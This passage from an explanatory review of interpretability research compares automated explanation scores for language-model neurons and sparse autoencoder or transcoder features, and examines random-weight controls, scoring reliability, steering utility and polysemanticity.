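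For most tasks, choosing neurons by their explanations worked about as well as choosing them at random, though it worked somewhat better for number neurons. Choosing neurons whose activations closely tracked the relevant words worked far better in every task.

The team never found a single neuron whose replacement changed the model's answer. The explanations could still be true, because a neuron could respond only to years while hundreds of others carry the same information. The success of the activation-based method is more damaging, because it shows that some groups of neurons did have a large effect and that GPT-4's explanations were little help in finding them. Huang and colleagues concluded that individual neurons are probably not the best units to study. But they did not test autoencoder features, so the audit does not show whether features with equally high scores would do better.

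### Features of models with random weights

A model with random weights has learned nothing, so its features are a useful check on the score. Bricken and colleagues examined the features of their shuffled one-layer model, which had scored higher than the trained model's features. Many fired on a single token, such as "span", "file" or "nature". Others fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of broad categories such as computer code, and they could not make much sense of these. They concluded that training gives a model's activations a richer structure than the distribution of tokens alone.

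In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test. They trained autoencoders on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and of several randomized versions of each model. In one version, they replaced every weight with a random number but kept the mean and variance of each weight matrix. In another, they did the same but left the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens when they enter the model, unchanged.

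The team scored 100 features from each autoencoder, mainly by fuzzing, in which a language model reads a feature's explanation and some text with certain tokens marked, then judges whether the marked tokens activate the feature. In the largest model, scores for the trained and randomized versions overlapped. The trained version had a clearer advantage in the smallest models. Detection, in which the language model only picks out the texts that activate the feature, also gave similar scores for trained and randomized models.

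The scores did fall almost to chance in one control, where the researchers gave a token a new random vector every time it appeared. So the method detects whether a feature has a consistent relationship to the text, but a random network can preserve such a relationship. Suppose the vector entering a layer is *Dz*, where *z* lists the few properties present in the text and the columns of *D* are their directions. Multiplying by a random matrix *W* gives *WDz*, which changes the directions but leaves *z* the same, so an autoencoder may still be able to find those properties. Heap and colleagues also found signs in small experiments that random networks can make their inputs sparser. They left open which effect explains the scores.

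They say that scores separated trained from random models in Bricken and colleagues' experiment, which is true of the output-token test but not of the main activation scores.

The two teams disagree less about the features themselves. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation spread across different tokens. Features of random models tended to fire on one or a few tokens in every layer, while features of trained models became less tied to particular tokens in later layers. The researchers claim only that the average score can't show whether autoencoders find anything extra in a trained model.

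A feature that fires only on "span" should get a high score, because that explanation is correct and complete. But the score does not show that the model learned something interesting. Features might outscore neurons even in a random network, so higher feature scores in a trained model do not by themselves show that the features are the units the model learned to use.

### How much the scoring procedure matters

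Scores also depend on decisions that have nothing to do with the unit. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, varied four of these: the collection of text, the random choice of activating examples, the explainer, and the wording of the explanation. They scored explanations of autoencoder features from Pythia-160M and the larger Apertus-8B using detection, fuzzing, simulation (OpenAI's original correlation), and purity, which measures whether a feature's strong activations are limited to the concept in its explanation.

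Together, these choices accounted for more of the variation in scores than the autoencoder's architecture did, for every kind of score and both models. For simulation scores on Pythia, the choice of examples alone accounted for 59 percent of the variation, and architecture for less than 7 percent.

The team also measured how consistently features kept their scores when one choice changed. A reliability of 1 means the differences between features stay the same, and a value near 0 means a feature's score in one run barely predicts its score in another. The first number in each cell is for Pythia and the second is for Apertus.

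| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collection of text | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.12, 0.11 |
| Choice of examples | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 | −0.01, −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 | 0.48, 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.65, 0.85 |

Simulation scores barely changed when the team reworded an explanation. But when they drew a new set of examples from the same collection, the old scores did not predict the new ones. The ten features with the highest simulation scores in one draw overlapped with the top ten in another about as much as expected by chance.

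Some variation between collections of text is legitimate, since a feature for legal terms may rarely activate on computer code. But reliability was also poor between two collections of general web text, where this explanation is less likely. The estimates are approximate because the team used one scoring model, one layer of each subject model and at most 267 features per condition.

The study compares autoencoders with one another and includes no neurons, so it does not overturn the finding that features score higher than neurons. Averages are also steadier than individual scores. If the errors in 100 scores are independent, the error in their average is a tenth as large as in a single score. Bricken and colleagues used a single procedure for both features and neurons, and so did the team that studied Claude 3 Sonnet. This removes many of the differences that worry van der Ben and colleagues,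 but a procedure can still favor one kind of unit, as reweighting the tokens showed in the one-layer model.

Comparing scores from different papers is much riskier. The average simulation score for the same Pythia autoencoder ranged from 0.57 to 0.71 across the four collections of text, so a difference of that size between two published averages could come entirely from the text used.

### Whether higher scores predict usefulness

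People also want to understand features so that they can use them, for example to steer a model. Steering means adding a feature's direction to the model's activations as it writes, to push the text towards a concept. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, tested whether autoencoders with better-explained features are also better for steering.

They trained 90 autoencoders on three language models, using five architectures and six levels of sparsity. For the interpretability score, a language model used each feature's description to predict which texts would activate it. For the steering score, another model gave the steered text three ratings from 0 to 2, for expressing the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The final score was their harmonic mean, so failing any one of them lowered it sharply.

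The researchers then checked, for every pair of autoencoders, whether the one with the higher interpretability score also had the higher steering score. Ignoring ties, it did in about 65 percent of pairs, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. This corresponds to a Kendall's τ of about 0.30, on a scale from −1 (the two rankings disagree on every pair) to 1 (they agree on every pair). The relationship was strongest among the sparsest autoencoders, with a τ of 0.54, and disappeared or possibly reversed among those with the most active features.

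A weak relationship between interpretability scores and steering is not surprising, because the score measures how well a description predicts when a feature fires, while steering depends on how the feature affects the output. A feature that accurately detects a concept may have little influence on what the model writes next.

Wang and colleagues then selected the features that most changed the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens. This at least roughly doubled the average steering score in all three models, raising it from 0.13 to 0.33 in Gemma-2-2B. The interpretability score did not predict which autoencoders would improve most (τ was about −0.07, with a confidence interval that includes zero). The team concluded that interpretability is at best irrelevant among the features that steer most effectively. The test doesn't fully support this conclusion, because they compared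 interpretability with the percentage improvement in steering, not with the final steering score. An autoencoder that steered badly at first could improve a great deal and still steer worse than the others.

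## Whether polysemanticity is what lowers neuron scores

Under the idealized 1/√*m* rule, polysemanticity alone could produce the average score of 0.147 in layer 10 of GPT-2 XL only if each neuron had about 46 equally common meanings. Far fewer meanings are enough if the explanations also make mistakes. For example, an explanation scores about 0.15 if it predicts every firing for one of five equally common meanings, but only 11 percent of the firings it predicts actually occur.

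Besides polysemanticity, OpenAI suspected that the explainer model and concepts too complex for a short phrase lowered neuron scores. Scores may also be lower because neurons fire on more tokens than features do, which leaves more activity to explain, and because some neurons may be easier to describe by the words they make the model output than by the text that activates them.

### Firing density

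If neurons score badly only because they fire so often, they should score as well as features once researchers ignore their weaker activity. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) made this comparison on Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They counted a neuron as active at a token only if it was among the 32 most active neurons there, or among the 256 most active in a looser version.

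They used fuzzing and detection, the two scores that Heap and colleagues later applied to random models. For detection, the language model judged 100 excerpts that activate each unit, spread evenly from its weakest activations to its strongest, and 100 that don't. The score is the share of correct answers, so guessing gives 0.5.

Detection is easier than simulation and costs about a sixth as much, because the language model doesn't have to identify which token activates the unit. It also covers weak activations, which top-and-random scoring mostly leaves out. But it penalizes overly broad explanations as little as top-and-random scoring does, because the inactive excerpts are random.

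These are the median scores:

| Units | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 131,000 features | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Gemma, 16,000 features | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Gemma, top 32 neurons | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Gemma, top 256 neurons | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| Llama, 262,000 residual stream features | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Llama, 262,000 MLP features | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Llama, top 32 neurons | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| Llama, top 256 neurons | 0.53 | 0.54 |
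| Random explanations | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Cutting the number of active neurons to an eighth raised the scores by at most 0.03. The smaller Gemma autoencoder also nearly matches the neurons' density. Gemma has 14,336 neurons per layer, so if 32 are active at a time, the average neuron fires on about 0.2 percent of tokens. The autoencoder typically has 35 to 50 of its 16,000 features active, or 0.2 to 0.3 percent. The features still score 0.11 higher on both tests, so density can't explain most of the gap.

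Explanations of Llama's neurons score barely better than random explanations. One possible reason is that both models use gated MLPs, in which a neuron's activation can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that positive and negative activations come from nearly perpendicular input directions and push the output in opposite ways, so they recommend treating each neuron as two units. An explanation that covers both signs therefore has to describe at least two meanings. This doesn't apply to GPT-2 XL, whose neurons never go far below zero.

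### Strong and weak activations

Shabalin and Piotrowski found that neurons score lower than transcoder features only at weaker activations. They used a sorting test, in which Claude Haiku 4.5 is given ten excerpts that activate one unit and ten that activate another, and must decide which group one more excerpt belongs to. Nobody writes an explanation, so a weak explainer can't lower the result.

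The result makes it unlikely that neurons have dozens of equally common meanings, at least among their strongest activations. With 46 equally common meanings, there is a 20 percent chance that at least one of a neuron's ten excerpts shares the meaning of the extra one, so Haiku would often have to guess. With five, the chance is 89 percent, so a neuron with a handful of meanings could still score well.

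The neurons in Gemma 3 4B look clear at their strongest activations, which is hard to reconcile with GPT-2 XL's low top-and-random scores. The two results come from different models and different tasks. Telling two units apart is much easier than predicting how strongly one of them fires on every token. For example, a neuron whose top excerpts all come from contracts would pass the sorting test even if no short phrase predicted which words in the contracts activate it.

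Neurons do seem to have separate meanings across a wider range of activations. The researchers collected up to 4,096 activating contexts for each of 50 random neurons, and a standard clustering algorithm divided each neuron's contexts into 16 groups according to which other neurons were active. Given two of a neuron's groups and a new excerpt, Claude Sonnet picked the right group 93 percent of the time. This suggests that the groups are coherent, but not that each neuron has 16 unrelated meanings. The researchers fixed the number of groups in advance, and the algorithm could also split the contexts of a neuron that responds to color words into recognizable groups for red, blue and green.

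One neuron in Gemma is polysemantic by any standard, firing on "red", "transparent", "visible" and "redirect". When Gemma translates the Russian word for "red", this neuron is active along with one for color words and one for "red", "ted" and "teddy". None of the three is specific to the color red. A transcoder feature that fires only on "red" has an output direction close to a weighted sum of four neurons, including the first two. This is how polysemanticity is supposed to work, with mixed units combining to form a clear one, but it is a case study of a single prompt.

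### Features that copy neurons

In later layers, many transcoder features don't combine neurons in this way. Shabalin and Piotrowski call a feature a "neuron feature" if its input and output directions both closely match those of one neuron. Two-thirds of the way through the models they studied, neuron features accounted for between 38 and 83 percent of all feature activations. The researchers saw similar patterns in autoencoders trained on MLP outputs.

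A neuron feature points in almost the same direction as its neuron, so if the feature is clearer, separating overlapping directions can't be the main reason. The main difference may be the threshold. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the typical neuron feature fired about a third as often as its neuron, on a subset of the contexts where the neuron fired. If neuron features score higher than their neurons, the likely reason is that they leave out weak activations. Scoring each neuron alongside its matching feature would test this directly.

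The remaining features may be less informative about the model. When the team trained transcoders twice from different random starting weights, more than half of the features that appeared in both runs were neuron features, except in the largest transcoder. The neuron features also accounted for nearly all of the transcoder's success at matching how the MLP's output responds to small changes in its input.

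Two earlier papers also suggested that neurons are better units than their scores imply. Arora and colleagues found that circuits made of neurons can be as small as circuits made of features. In *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) applied a threshold to neurons and treated them as autoencoder features. According to Shabalin and Piotrowski, these neurons can match learned dictionaries on standard benchmarks. Neither result requires neurons to be monosemantic. For example, a circuit for one task can be small even if its neurons do other things on other texts.

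Transcoders have a clear advantage over neurons on very specific concepts. For each of 1,500 common word pairs, such as "social security", Shabalin and Piotrowski chose the single unit in the first six layers that best detected it. They checked whether the pair appeared in the text that most strongly activated that unit. In Gemma 3 4B, it did for 75.6 percent of the pairs when the units were transcoder features and 0.0 percent when they were neurons. In Alibaba's Qwen 3 4B, the figures were 21.7 and 0.6 percent, and a simpler transcoder design reached only 2.6 percent.

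Small groups of neurons still detected the pairs almost perfectly, so the neurons carry the information even though no single neuron is devoted to it, as we would expect if neurons are polysemantic. But the transcoder has 262,144 features per layer, compared with Gemma's 10,240 neurons, so it has far more room for narrow units. The researchers also aren't sure that Gemma itself represents each pair separately.

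### Several explanations per neuron

If neurons score badly because one phrase can't cover several meanings, explaining each meaning separately should raise their scores. Liu and colleagues designed NeuronScope to do this. GPT-4o writes broad explanations from the texts that activate a neuron most strongly, then splits them into single conditions such as "fires on the # symbol in code comments". A clustering algorithm groups similar conditions, and GPT-4o rewrites one explanation from each group for up to five rounds, using its scores as feedback. The method found an average of 2.2 to 5.5 meanings per neuron, depending on the model and layer.

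The main experiment compares split explanations before and after rewriting, so it doesn't test whether splitting helps. Rewriting raised the average score by 0.05 to 0.10, for example from 0.33 to 0.39 in layer 10 of Llama 3.1 8B. The number of meanings stayed the same, so the gain is evidence that scores are low partly because of poor wording.

The comparison between models is more suggestive. NeuronScope found about twice as many meanings per neuron in Llama as in the smaller Gemma 2 2B (4.9 versus 2.4), and Llama's final scores were lower (0.46 versus 0.61). Polysemanticity would produce this pattern, but so would vague initial explanations, which could split into more pieces and also predict activations less well.

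Some of the meanings are not distinct. For one Llama neuron, NeuronScope listed the word "Rolla" (a city in Missouri), towns known for a particular institution, and the names of any towns. The second includes the first, and the third includes both. A method from the research lab Transluce had given the same neuron a single description, the names of certain US cities that often appear alongside a university. Liu and colleagues also studied only the 200 neurons in each layer that fired most often, which may not be typical. Even if all 5.5 meanings were real and equally common, the 1/√*m* rule would give a score of 0.43, far above the average for GPT-2 XL.

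A stronger explainer may not help much, at least for features. When Paulo and colleagues replaced Llama 3.1 70B with Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person, the median detection and fuzzing scores changed by no more than 0.01. They did not repeat this comparison with neurons.

The examples that the explainer receives can matter more. One feature fires on "buffer", "buffet", "buff" and "Buffy". When the explainer saw only the strongest examples, it described the concept of a buffer, and that explanation scored 0.74 on detection. With random activating examples, the explanation included several of the other words and scored 0.93. OpenAI gave GPT-4 only top excerpts, so some of its neuron explanations may have been too narrow for the same reason. Meanings are also hard to count, because this feature has several if we count the words' definitions but only one if we count their shared spelling.

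### Units that are clearer from their effects

A unit can have a clear effect on the output even if the texts that activate it seem unrelated. Paulo and colleagues found a feature in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model write words about reputation. The feature activates where such words are likely to come next. This pattern is hard to describe in terms of the preceding text, and the feature's explanation scored only 0.6 on detection.

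To look for more features like this, they strengthened one feature at a time while Gemma wrote. They then measured whether the resulting text made a description of the feature's effect easier for another language model to predict. In layer 32, features with lower fuzzing scores did slightly better on this test on average. Some units that look meaningless from their inputs may therefore have a simple function.

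The same can be true of neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski describe a neuron in Gemma 3 27B that fires on an apology, on the phrase "good news/bad news" and on a notice about members viewing a web page. These texts have little in common, but the neuron makes "sorry" and "apologies" more likely to come next. The researchers found it while looking for neurons related to distress, so it doesn't show how common such neurons are.

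### Training neurons to specialize

Explanation scores rose when OpenAI trained models to have fewer neurons active at a time. Bricken and colleagues doubted that sparsity alone would make neurons monosemantic, and a model with a single neuron shows why. Suppose four inputs are equally common, each is followed by a different token, and the neuron can only be on or off. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct token.

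If the neuron fires on one input, the model can predict the next token with certainty whenever the neuron is on. When it is off, the model's best prediction gives each of the other three tokens a probability of 1/3, for a loss of ln 3. The average loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires on two inputs, the model can narrow the next token down to two possibilities whether the neuron is on or off, so the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Because this loss is lower, training favors the neuron that fires on two inputs.

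This is polysemanticity without superposition, because the model represents the two inputs identically instead of storing them along overlapping directions. No autoencoder could therefore recover them from the neuron's activations. With four neurons, each input could have its own neuron and the loss would be zero, even if only one neuron were active at a time. Sparse activity may therefore produce monosemantic neurons only if the model has enough neurons.

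In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on simple children's stories. Each layer had 8,192 MLP neurons, but only the eight most active could fire at each token. GPT-4o-mini described 100 random neurons based on the texts that activated them most, then used each description to classify 20 new texts, half of which activated the neuron.

| Model | Neurons per layer | Accuracy |
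|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 8,192 | 0.866 |
| Dense, same width | 8,192 | 0.667 |
| Dense, same loss | 1,024 | 0.605 |
| Guessing | – | 0.500 |

Width alone helped only a little, so most of the improvement came from sparsity. The team also trained narrow sparse models but reports no accuracy for them. The one-neuron example suggests that neurons in these models would remain polysemantic.

Sparse training also makes each neuron fire less often, on about 0.1 percent of tokens on average, so this experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of firing less often from the effect of having fewer meanings. But Paulo and colleagues gained very little by ignoring all but the most active neurons in ordinary models. Although the models and tests differ, this suggests sparse training changes what the neurons respond to and doesn't just remove their weak activity.

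Korznikov and colleagues then reversed the process by training a dense layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate one of the sparse layers. Each dense neuron mixed many sparse ones, about 150 of which made up 80 percent of the mixture. One dense neuron combined four sparse neurons that respond to "own", "they", "together" and "upon" and make quite different words more likely.

The experiment shows that compressing a layer into fewer neurons can make them polysemantic. Sparse neurons that often fire together tended to end up in the same dense neurons, so each dense neuron may have fewer than 150 unrelated meanings. The team measured the mixing but not how well GPT-4o-mini could explain the resulting neurons, so the experiment doesn't show how much each additional meaning lowers a score.
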